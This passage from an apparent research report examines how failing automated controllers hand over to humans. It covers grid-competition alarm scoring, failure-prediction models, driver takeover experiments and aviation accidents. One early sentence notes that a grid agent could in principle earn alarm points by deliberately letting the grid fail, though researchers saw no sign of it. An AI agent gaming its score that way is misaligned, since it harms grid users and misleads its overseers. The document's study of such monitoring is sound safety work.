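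100 × (1 − (5 / 25)²) × 2/3 = 96 × 2/3 = 64

All nine valid alarms in the published results fit the squared version. Eight of them named the wrong area.

| Alarm before blackout | Printed formula | Squared version | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 min | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 min | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 min | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 min | 40 | 56 | 56 |

The organizers therefore seem to have used a more lenient rule than the one they published. The difference does not affect which alarms counted as valid.

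Alarms made up 30% of an agent's total score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest. An agent that had already sent an alarm could in principle gain alarm points by letting the grid fail at the right moment. Marot and colleagues saw no sign of this in the failures they examined.

### What the best agents achieved

The competition attracted 100 participants. The organizers tested the agents on 24 simulated weeks.

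| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

Both agents failed in seven of the same weeks, which suggests that those weeks were hard for any agent of this kind.

The two agents missed seven blackouts in total. For six of them, the best alarm came exactly 10 minutes before the blackout, which was too late to count. For the seventh, it came 75 minutes before, which was too early. The late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line, after which the grid collapsed quickly.

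The nine valid alarms came at a useful time, 15 to 45 minutes before the blackout, but only one named the right area, so an operator who trusted them would probably have looked in the wrong place. Picking one of the three areas at random would have been right about three times in nine.

False alarms were common too. The winner kept the grid running for about 132 simulated days in total, so its alarm rate implies roughly 80 alarms, of which five were useful warnings. The runner-up's figures imply about 105 alarms, of which four were useful. Some of the other alarms may have marked real danger that the agent then escaped, but an operator would still have had to study the grid each time.

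The winning agent raised an alarm only when it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. It used a neural network to predict how each action would change the spare capacity on the lines, searched for sequences of up to four actions using these predictions, and checked the best ones in the simulator. This method is appealing because an alarm means that the agent found no remedy, not merely that the situation was unfamiliar. The runner-up tried one action at a time and raised alarms mostly by rules, such as whether any line was overloaded. It also used a trained model to estimate whether an alarm was appropriate, which added a few points to its alarm score in validation tests.

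Some of the good timing may have been luck. In two of the weeks, both agents sent their last alarm at about the right moment and then ran out of budget. Marot and colleagues think the agents would probably have sent another if they could have, so these alarms are weak evidence that the agents predicted when the grid would fail.

### Why better agents are harder to monitor

Marot and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, which may be more informative than the competition. They combined two sets of alarm rules with two agents, one that did nothing and one that simulated many possible actions and chose among them.

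The simple rules raised an alarm when one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. The improved rules also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, and raised an alarm if any of these losses would cause a serious overload. Neither agent completed any of the 24 scenarios, so there were 24 blackouts to predict for each agent.

| | Passive agent | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
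| Valid alarms with simple rules | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Valid alarms with improved rules | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

When the passive agent faces a disconnected line and an overload, a blackout is very likely because the agent does nothing about them. The capable agent can often fix the problem, but the rules raise an alarm anyway, which may leave too little of the attention budget for a later alarm that matters. The blackouts that the capable agent does not prevent also tend to have more complicated causes, which simple rules do not detect.

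With only 24 scenarios, the capable agent's improvement from 10 to 13 could be due to chance. The gap between 21 and 13 is harder to attribute to chance. As with the emergency-braking program described earlier, the safeguard did worse when the controller was better.

This also limits how far the competition's results apply to current controllers. Agents have improved since 2021, and their remaining failures may be harder to predict than those in these tests.

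### Predicting failures from the state of the grid

*Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) draws on far more failures, 39,635 in total. The researchers ran three agents on a larger simulated grid with 118 substations, testing each agent 10 times on each of 1,662 week-long scenarios. The passive agent failed in 99% of its runs. The two more advanced agents, which rearranged substations when lines came close to their limits, failed in about 70%.

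The researchers sorted the failures into five groups by the state of the grid just before the end. The table shows the three largest.

| Main feature of the failure | Passive agent | Two advanced agents |
|---|---|---|
| Many disconnected lines | 56% | 12% and 12% |
| Many rearranged substations | 10% | 61% and 58% |
| Low demand in parts of the grid | 26% | 19% and 22% |

This supports the idea that capable agents fail differently, although part of the contrast is inevitable because a passive agent does not rearrange substations. The difference in line loading matters more for alarms. Five minutes before the failures with many disconnected lines, the most heavily loaded line was at 143% of its limit on average, compared with only 103% before the failures with many rearranged substations. The second kind of failure, the most common among advanced agents, therefore gave a much weaker sign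 of overload.

Lehna and colleagues then trained several models to predict failures. Each model received the state of the grid at one moment and predicted one of four outcomes: survival, or failure in 25, 15 or 5 minutes. The best was LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees. It was 82% accurate across the four outcomes and 87% accurate at distinguishing survival from failure. Both figures come from scenarios that the model had not trained on, and the 87% figure was the same on states from a separate validation environment.

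Half of the test states were survivals, so a model that always predicted survival would have scored 50%. The researchers chose the survivals from moments when at least one line was heavily loaded, which made the test harder and more realistic. But in real operation, far more than half of the states would be survivals, so most alarms could still be false.

The model was least reliable when an operator would still have time to act. For states 25 minutes before a failure, its predicted probability of survival averaged 38%. For states five minutes before, it usually predicted failure with high confidence, but under the rules of the 2021 competition that warning comes too late for an operator to use. The 87% figure combines these easy late cases with the harder early ones.

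The test also counted a state as survival if the grid lasted at least another 30 minutes, so a warning 35 minutes ahead, the ideal in the competition, would have counted as a false alarm. Researchers would have to retrain the model with different labels before using it to warn operators that early.

Some failures leave no time for this kind of warning. About 10% of failures followed an attack on one particular line, after which the grid collapsed in less than 15 minutes whatever the agent did. Before the attack, there was no problem for the model to detect. Lehna and colleagues consider this vulnerability a flaw in the simulated grid's design.

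An alarm could instead warn that the grid would not survive the loss of a certain line. The improved rules in Marot and colleagues' experiment did this, and van der Sar and colleagues mention timely alerts about dangerous line losses among the tasks organizers have since added to the competitions. Such a warning can come hours before any line fails. But if the line stays in service, nothing happens, and the operator may see the warning as a false alarm.

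### Alarm functions in AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, partly funded Lehna and colleagues' work. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027, and its partners include RTE and TenneT, which operates the Dutch high-voltage grid and a large part of Germany's.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how the project expects people and AI to share the work on a grid. The AI system identifies situations that need attention, ideally a few hours ahead. It then recommends an action, predicts the action's effect and gives a confidence level. The operator can accept the action, ask for more information or look for a different action. The operator therefore makes every decision, and low confidence is a reason to examine a recommendation more closely.

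The European Commission's CORDIS summary, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, reports that by September 2025 the project's researchers had improved failure prediction with graph neural networks, which represent the grid as a network of connected points, and had worked on conformal prediction. For evaluation, they had defined 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios, and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. The summary contains no results from operators.

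The project is releasing its software as an open-source platform called AINETUS. Bessa's February 2026 presentation, *AINETUS*, listed failure prediction and uncertainty estimates among the platform's alarm functions. The partners planned to combine the separate components in April 2026 and publish new versions until March 2027. LF Energy, the foundation that hosts the platform, puts it at the "sandbox" stage on its page *AINETUS* and lists smart alarm management as future work.

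These alarm functions could eventually allow a test that the 2021 competition lacked, in which real operators respond to an agent's warnings. So far, the only trial with power grid operators in CORDIS's list of the project's publications is of another tool, GridOptions.

### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions is one of the first AI-based tools to help operators make decisions in the control room of a high-voltage grid. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that it recommends changes to substations and lines that would relieve overloads expected later that day or the next, but does not carry them out. An operator compares several plans, chooses one and arranges the switching, giving some instructions by telephone.

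The tool finds its plans by searching through possible actions, so it is not a learned controller in the sense used here. It is still relevant because the operator never gives up control, which avoids a sudden handover. A bad plan does no harm unless the operator adopts it, and the operator has hours to check it with ordinary grid calculations. A busy operator might still accept a bad plan without checking it properly.

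Its designers try to reduce this danger by showing several plans, with their strengths and weaknesses, instead of a single recommendation. Operators care about more than overloads. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at TenneT, judges plans by four criteria taken from grid companies' practice. These include the highest line loading after the loss of any single component and the number of switching actions. A plan with slightly higher loading but fewer actions might be easier for an operator to check and carry out.

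*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a control-room test of GridOptions with all eight of the TenneT senior operators who used it. One at a time, they each worked through 11 small tasks. All eight finished, four of them without help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Their average score for trust in AI tools was lower, at 69.

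Three of the operators then used the tool more freely, and all three reported almost no workload. The researchers had chosen two of the three because they had done especially well on the first tasks. No session took place under stress or included a case in which the tool gave poor advice. The trial therefore shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they would notice when it is wrong.

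Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that GridOptions also still needs estimates of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability. They suggest that it could alert operators when it recommends an action for the first time. They would consider giving the AI more independence only after the current version has proved reliable.

TenneT's operators also described why no single warning time suits every decision. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators had plenty of time a day ahead, but the weather forecasts were uncertain. Close to real time, they knew what the problem was but had to act quickly.

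Koster and colleagues propose different ways of working for each stage. A day ahead, the operator and the AI would compare plans for several possible forecasts. Later, the AI would keep checking the chosen plan against new forecasts and alert the operator when conditions went beyond its limits. The alert could arrive hours before an overload. These are designs for a future interface, and the researchers have not yet tested them with operators.

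### What simulated grids leave out

A valid alarm in the 2021 competition could still leave an operator too little time to act. The organizers measured the time from the alarm to the blackout, not the lead time. An alarm 15 minutes before a blackout counted as valid, but it would have come too late in the earlier grid example, where the power station needed 20 minutes to respond.

The attention budget also assumes that every alarm is equally demanding, whether it comes on a quiet night or during a busy evening. It limits how many false alarms operators receive but does not model how they respond to them. Researchers could measure both effects by giving trained operators control of the simulated grid when an alarm sounds. An easier first test would be to give control to a stronger agent instead and see how often it prevents the blackout.

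Predicting failure is easier in the simulator than on a real grid. The simulator's agents receive the complete state of the grid at every step and can test an action on the same model that will calculate the result. Tjhay and colleagues note that missing or wrong data are common in real networks. The winning agent's alarms depended on searching for a remedy in the simulator. If the model were inaccurate, the agent might find a remedy that would not work on the real grid, and so send no alarm.

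The task also leaves out much of an operator's job. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that the simulator handles voltage control and balances supply and demand by itself. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with several grid companies, adds that real grids can have thousands of connection points, and that the simulator uses realistic but artificial data. The simulator also lets agents make connections that are impossible in many real substations.

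In their tests of standard learning methods, some simulated controllers were far from usable. On a grid with 14 substations, the best one kept the power on for an average of 99% of a month, with help from simple rules. On grids with 36 or 118 substations and an opponent, none averaged more than 29%. The training runs were short, and specialized agents do better. But no grid company would use a controller that failed so often, and the failures of a controller good enough to use are likely to be harder to predict.

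Real blackouts may also have different causes from those in the competition. Grid companies normally operate so that the loss of any single component does not cause a blackout. On a well-run grid, a blackout would therefore more often require several things to go wrong together, such as a second line failing while the first is under repair. The competition's opponent attacked only one line at a time, and those attacks led to many of the late alarms. The published alarm results contain little evidence about combined failures.

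## Experiments on how long people need to take over

The 2021 grid competition tested alarms without real operators. Most experiments with real people have used driving simulators. The simulated car drives itself for a while, a takeover request sounds, and researchers record what the driver does next.

Drivers usually begin to brake or steer within two or three seconds of an urgent request. They need longer to understand the traffic around them, and in one experiment their steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. A warning that gives drivers enough time to start braking or steering may therefore still come too late for them to do it well.

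### Time to the first action

Most experiments measure takeover time, the interval between a request to take over and the driver's first deliberate action, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. If there is no request, the interval starts when the hazard appears. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

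The longest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had no reason to hurry. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations, most of which left no more than eight seconds before a collision, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which isolates individual causes.

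| Difference between conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Request instead of no request | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request with sound instead of only a visual one | 1.41 s faster |

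The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each.

Takeover time is partly the driver's choice. Drivers who have more time use some of it before they act, so raising the alarm two seconds earlier gives them less than two extra seconds for the maneuver. Drivers also take over faster with practice, but they get little of it in a car that seldom fails, so real drivers may be slower than these averages.

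### Five seconds of warning against seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested two warning times in a motion simulator at BMW in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*. Thirty-two employees sat in a car that drove itself at 120 km/h while they worked on a visual search task. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved away and revealed a crash blocking the lane. A request to take over sounded at that moment, either five or seven seconds before the car would have hit it. The researchers left out four drivers who had been paying more attention to the road. A separate group of 13 drove the same route manually and received no request.

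| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, drivers taking over | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, drivers already in control | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration combines braking and swerving, and a high value means the tires are closer to losing their grip. Even with seven seconds, drivers taking over maneuvered harder than manual drivers who had only five.

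*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists the average time to the first action as 2.10 seconds in the five-second group and 2.89 seconds in the seven-second group. Drivers in the seven-second group therefore used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds before acting, which left them about 1.2 more seconds for the maneuver.

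Only a few drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The next lane was empty, but a driver who reacted quickly without looking could have hit a car in the blind spot if one had been there.

The groups were small, with 15 and 13 drivers taking over and five and eight driving by hand. The difference in peak acceleration between the two warning times could easily be due to chance, though the difference between drivers taking over and drivers already in control is less likely to be. Seven seconds has since become a common choice in experiments, but these results do not show that it is enough. That much warning is also hard to provide, because at 120 km/h the car would have to recognize the crash from 233 meters away.

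### Handovers without a deadline

A planned handover, such as one before a motorway exit, does not require an emergency reaction. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control of a simulated car at 70 mph when they could choose the moment. A voice asked them to take over, with prior instructions to do so only when they felt safe. They had no other task in one drive and read in another.

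The thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* reports a median takeover time of 4.6 seconds when drivers were not reading and 6.1 seconds when they were, compared with 2.5 seconds in the earlier studies that the researchers reviewed. The slowest takeovers in the two conditions took 25.8 and 21.0 seconds, respectively.

A request to take or give back control came every 30 to 45 seconds, so each of these drivers took over about 12 times. Even with this practice, some needed more than 20 seconds, which suggests that a system should announce a planned handover at least half a minute ahead. The median takeover time would be too little warning, because half of all takeovers take longer.

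### Time to understand the situation

Understanding is harder to time than braking because it involves no particular movement. Researchers infer it from where people look, what they can report and whether they choose sensible actions.

In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues recorded the eye movements and arm muscle activity of 15 drivers during simulated emergencies. The drivers first scanned the mirrors and the road, then fixed their gaze on one area and began to steer. When they had less time, they scanned more briefly, and the researchers think the drivers may have understood less of the situation as a result. The drivers also sometimes chose a lane before they had finished scanning. A short takeover time can therefore mean that the driver acted before fully assessing the situation.

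Longer notice seems to help. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* compared five seconds of notice with 50 in non-urgent handovers. The 16 drivers controlled their speed better and were more aware of the situation when they had 50 seconds. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) cites another experiment in which awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds of notice.

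People also want to know why they have to take over. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car in real Dutch traffic jams. Each sat at a dummy steering wheel in the back and thought aloud while a hidden person drove. When a colored screen and a sound signaled that they should take over, they immediately checked their surroundings and looked for the reason.

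A monitor that detects roadworks could display that reason, but many of the monitors described earlier produce only a score. From a score alone, the driver would know that something might be wrong but would still have to find out what.

### Time until control is steady

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied what happens after the automation switches off. They analyzed data from 37 drivers on a simulated motorway with a 70 mph limit. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds.

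Drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds after the automation switched off. The corrections then increased sharply and settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph has traveled more than a kilometer. Drivers watched the road more steadily when the automation switched off on schedule. With the system that monitored their gaze, about half had learned by the third switch-off to keep the automation on by looking ahead.

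This does not mean that drivers are unable to control the car for 40 seconds. The motorway had gentle curves and the switch-offs did not coincide with an emergency, so drivers may have seen little need to correct their steering at first. Other experiments have found shorter times, as the table shows. Times are measured from the request in some studies and from the switch-off or the takeover in others.

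| What became steady | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Steering in an emergency, three example drivers | about 6 s | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
| Speed and weaving on a city road | 8–10 s | Gruden and colleagues |
| Drivers' own judgment, when they said "stable" | 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 s in three experiments | Cited by Gruden and colleagues |
| Attention to the road ahead, real roads | at least 15 s | Cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues |
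| Steering corrections on a motorway | 35–40 s | Merat and colleagues |

Gruden and colleagues also found that drivers' heart rate and skin conductance took longer to return to normal than their driving did. They cite one experiment in which about a quarter of drivers still had trouble staying in their lane more than five minutes after taking over.

The time budget described earlier ends when the person starts the right action, on the assumption that they then carry it out competently. A second hazard soon after the handover would test that assumption. For example, a driver who takes over from a failing controller and brakes for the first problem may still steer badly if the road bends sharply 10 seconds after the handover.

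Recordings from ordinary driving also show that danger can grow after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 takeovers in which a car was closing on the vehicle ahead when its driver assistance switched off. They measured time to collision, the time until the two vehicles would hit at their current closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Some of this is unavoidable, since the gap keeps closing until the brakes have slowed the car enough.

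### How much warning to give

Liang and colleagues tabulated the warning times recommended in 11 experiments, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of the 11, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest warning the researchers had tested. The range may therefore depend as much on the choice of test conditions as on what drivers need.

Liang and colleagues propose adapting the warning to the driver:

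warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the maneuver. In the experiments that reported enough data, the recommended warning was on average six seconds longer than the typical takeover time. With a six-second buffer, a driver who is watching the road and will probably react in two seconds might get eight seconds of warning, and one who is holding a phone and needs four seconds might get ten. The car could predict the takeover time from cameras and from sensors in the steering wheel and pedals.

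This approach works when the location of the car's limit is known in advance and the takeover request can be timed accordingly. A failure monitor allows much less control over timing, because it can raise an alarm only after detecting signs of trouble. If those signs appear three seconds before harm and the driver is predicted to need 10 seconds, the prediction is useful only if the car can slow down or stop by itself.

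Drivers usually respond more safely when they are asked to take over earlier, as Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) conclude in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*. But Liang and colleagues warn that very long notice can reduce alertness, and that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. This mistake could be a particular problem for monitors that detect subtle signs of failure, because the driver may look up and see an ordinary road.

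### Showing people the automation's uncertainty

A takeover request is either issued or not, whereas an uncertainty display shows how confident the automation is, so that people can start paying attention before they have to act.

In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested a display that continuously showed how well a car could drive itself. They had 59 drivers travel through simulated snow, some with the display and the rest without it. Those with the display took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, and the researchers interpreted this lower trust as more accurate.

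In the same year, Johannes Beller and colleagues tested a symbol that told drivers when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a greater time to collision. They also seemed more aware of the situation and of the automation's fallibility, yet they rated the system as more trustworthy. The displays improved takeovers in both experiments, but trust rose in this one and fell in the other. Average ratings can't show whether trust is accurate, so researchers also have to check whether people rely on the automation more when it works and less when it doesn't.

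In 2019, Alexander Kunze and colleagues reported on a display that showed the automation's uncertainty with an animated heartbeat and a number. Drivers adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed, and they took over more safely. However, the display increased their workload and interfered with the other visual task they were doing, which partly defeats the purpose of automation that lets people do something else.

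An alert can also signal uncertainty without asking for a takeover. Slides by Merat (2017) describe an experiment with such an alert by Tyron Louw and colleagues at the University of Leeds. Insurance Journal (2016) reports the team's conclusion that drivers need at least six seconds and some cues from the vehicle to avoid an accident. The six-second figure does not show whether an uncertainty alert works better than an ordinary takeover request.

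In simulators, researchers can make the display show uncertainty when trouble is coming, but a learned controller's own estimate may not. If the controller is confidently wrong, as in the ambulance example, the display would reassure the driver just when they need to take over. The experiments support showing people good uncertainty estimates, but they provide little evidence about the effect of bad ones.

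### What false alarms and misses do to people

Psychologists distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance.

In 2007, Stephen Dixon and colleagues tested how an alarm system's misses and false alarms affect the people using it. Participants tracked a target while the system helped them watch for equipment failures. As expected, misses mainly reduced reliance, which is people's tendency to trust the system when it is silent. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, the tendency to respond when an alarm sounds, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did. People who had seen many false alarms apparently came to distrust both the system's alarms and its silence.

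Most alarms from failure monitors are likely to be false, which could lead people to ignore the true ones. But false alarms do not always have this effect. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analyzed records of collision alerts from five US air traffic control centers. Nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them any later. Controllers often redirected aircraft before the alert sounded.

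The air traffic controllers were already watching the traffic and could judge each alert for themselves. A driver who is reading has to look up and assess the road before knowing whether an alarm is real, which takes most of the effort of a takeover. The air traffic result may therefore apply better to grid operators than to drivers. In addition, more than half of the air traffic alerts were true, whereas fewer than 5% of alarms are true when a monitor raises 20 false ones for each true one.

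A tool that misses a problem can be dangerous even for experts. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers a tool that pointed out aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool improved their performance when it was reliable. When it missed one conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without it.

### Handovers that require a longer diagnosis

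Driving experiments measure reactions in seconds, but operators of industrial plants may need minutes to work out what has gone wrong. In 2012, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues studied this kind of work with a simulated life-support system. Participants had to find and manage faults with help from one of three automated aids, which differed in how much of the work they did. They performed better with an aid, but when they had to work without it again, only those who had used the most automated one had difficulty.

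With all three aids, some participants also failed to check the automation's diagnoses properly. This matters when a controller explains its alarm at handover. The explanation could save the operator several minutes if it is correct, but could send them after the wrong fault if it isn't. This is a realistic concern because most of the useful alarms in the grid competition named the wrong area.

The GridOptions trial involved working grid operators but no sudden handover. In the life-support experiment, participants did lose the automation, but their task was simplified. Neither study shows how long a grid operator would take to rescue a grid from a failing learned controller.

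### How the experiments differ from real failures

Participants in takeover experiments generally know that they will have to take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each driver faced nine takeovers. Every request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started and seven seconds before the car would collide. A driver who commutes for months without a request will probably react more slowly, even without any long-term loss of vigilance and skill.

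The warnings are also unusually reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, 486 of the 520 average takeover times came from conditions with a takeover request. *When Context Dominates* (2026) also used a sound to announce each pedestrian or crash that required a takeover. Gold and colleagues told their participants that the system was flawless so that they would concentrate on the other task. The results therefore show how people respond to warnings they have good reason to trust.

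The simulator can bias the results in either direction. Participants cannot get hurt, which may encourage a relaxed response, but Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite research in which drivers responded faster on real roads than in simulators. Their own participants mostly kept watching the traffic even though they were free to look away. But these participants were driving assessors on a short trip, and ordinary owners may behave differently once the novelty has worn off.

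Real cars may also give far less warning than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two vehicles in situations that made them leave their lane. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. The shortest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found, 0.69 seconds, is longer than either warning.

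## Gradual degradation, abrupt disengagement and mode confusion

In most takeover experiments, the automation returns full control at once. It can also withdraw gradually, which gives the person more time but also more to keep track of. The main danger is mode confusion, an operator's mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in or what that mode does. Mode confusion is a common cause of automation surprise, in which a system behaves in a way its operator doesn't expect.

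### Three ways to withdraw

In an abrupt disengagement, the controller stops performing all its functions at once. In graceful degradation, it gives them up in steps. For example, a car might stop steering but keep controlling its speed. In shared control, the controller and the person both act on the machine while the controller's share shrinks.

| | What the person must know | By when |
|---|---|---|
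| Stop at once | That they now control everything, what the machine is doing and why the controller stopped | Before the machine drifts into danger, perhaps within seconds |
| Shed functions in steps | Which functions and protections remain, and whether the others will return by themselves | Before they next rely on a lost function |
| Share control | How much the controller is still contributing, and how fast that is falling | Before its share is too small to do the job |

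A simple form of shared control blends two commands:

command = s × controller's command + (1 − s) × person's command

Here s is the controller's share. Suppose a bend requires 10 degrees of steering, and s falls steadily from 1 to 0 over five seconds. A driver who also steers 10 degrees keeps the car on course. If the driver does nothing, the steering weakens by 2 degrees each second, so the car starts to drift gradually instead of suddenly.

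Blending the controller's and driver's commands is dangerous when they disagree. If the controller steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the driver steers 10 degrees right, the commands cancel out when weighted equally (s = 0.5), and the car drives straight at the obstacle. Shared control therefore suits a controller that is approaching a known limit better than one that has misread the road.

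### Air France Flight 447

Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested, when its speed readings failed and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The final report by the French accident investigator BEA describes what the crew did next.

| Time | Seconds since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. One copilot takes the controls. |
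| 2:10:10 | 5 | A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other copilot notices that the speed readings have gone and mentions the change of control law. |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left speed display becomes correct again. |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns at about this time. |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The recordings end. All 228 people on board die. |

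The first few seconds show the danger of abrupt disengagement. The crew learned of the problem from the disconnection alarm, not from the speed displays. Within two seconds, the aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees while nobody was touching the controls. The copilot who took over made large, abrupt control movements and pulled the nose up. BEA attributes the size of these movements to surprise, a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude, and the unfamiliar control law.

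A control law is the set of rules the aircraft's computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Under normal law, the computers prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. When the computers lost reliable speed readings, they switched to alternate law, which lacks this protection. This was a form of graceful degradation, since the pilots could still steer but had lost a safeguard.

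The copilot who was flying may not have understood the change. BEA suggests that he may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which would have made the stall warning seem false. Neither copilot mentioned the warning during the 54 seconds it sounded.

A second mode had changed. The flight director, a pair of bars showing pilots where to point the aircraft, disappeared and later came back. It had been guiding the crew to hold their altitude, but shortly before the long stall warning it began guiding them to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The crew never called out the new mode, and the copilot probably tried to follow the bars.

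The displays gave the crew little help. The computers switched to alternate law because of a check designed to detect problems such as several iced probes, but no message indicated that the speed readings were unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the crew fear flying too fast. Later, the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

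The sudden disconnection made the first mistake more likely, but it does not explain why the crew failed to correct it. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and when the long stall warning began, lowering the nose could still have brought the aircraft back within its limits. Confusion about which protections remained plausibly explains part of the failure, but the pilots' beliefs can only be inferred from their recorded words and actions.

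### An autopilot that stayed on too long

On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot masked a growing problem until reaching the limit of its ability to compensate. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet on February 19, 1985, when its outer right engine lost power. The other engines pushed the aircraft to the right. The autopilot turned the control wheel left to compensate, but it could not use the rudder and could turn the wheel only 22.9 degrees.

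| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The captain was watching the falling airspeed and did not notice the bank. He disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster. Over the next three or four seconds, the wheel returned to center, removing the correction the autopilot had been making. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet, and two people suffered serious injuries.

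The NTSB found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The wheel's position was an early sign, but the captain's hands were not on it and he did not normally check it when scanning his instruments. An alarm at 60% of the autopilot's limit, like the one in the tire example, would have sounded at least 100 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot.

The autopilot was only one cause. The captain's training called for him to disconnect it and use the rudder when the engine first lost power, and the NTSB found that the probable cause was his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments. But an earlier disengagement or an alarm would have made the aircraft much easier for him to fly.

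### What pilots misunderstand about modes

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied how airline pilots used the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route. They first asked pilots to describe times when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. Many of the surprises were mode changes the pilots had not commanded. For example, if a climb was so steep that the aircraft's speed fell too low, the system switched to another mode to protect it, and the rate of climb could change sharply.

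Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long route in a training simulator. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. Most handled routine tasks well but had trouble with unusual situations.

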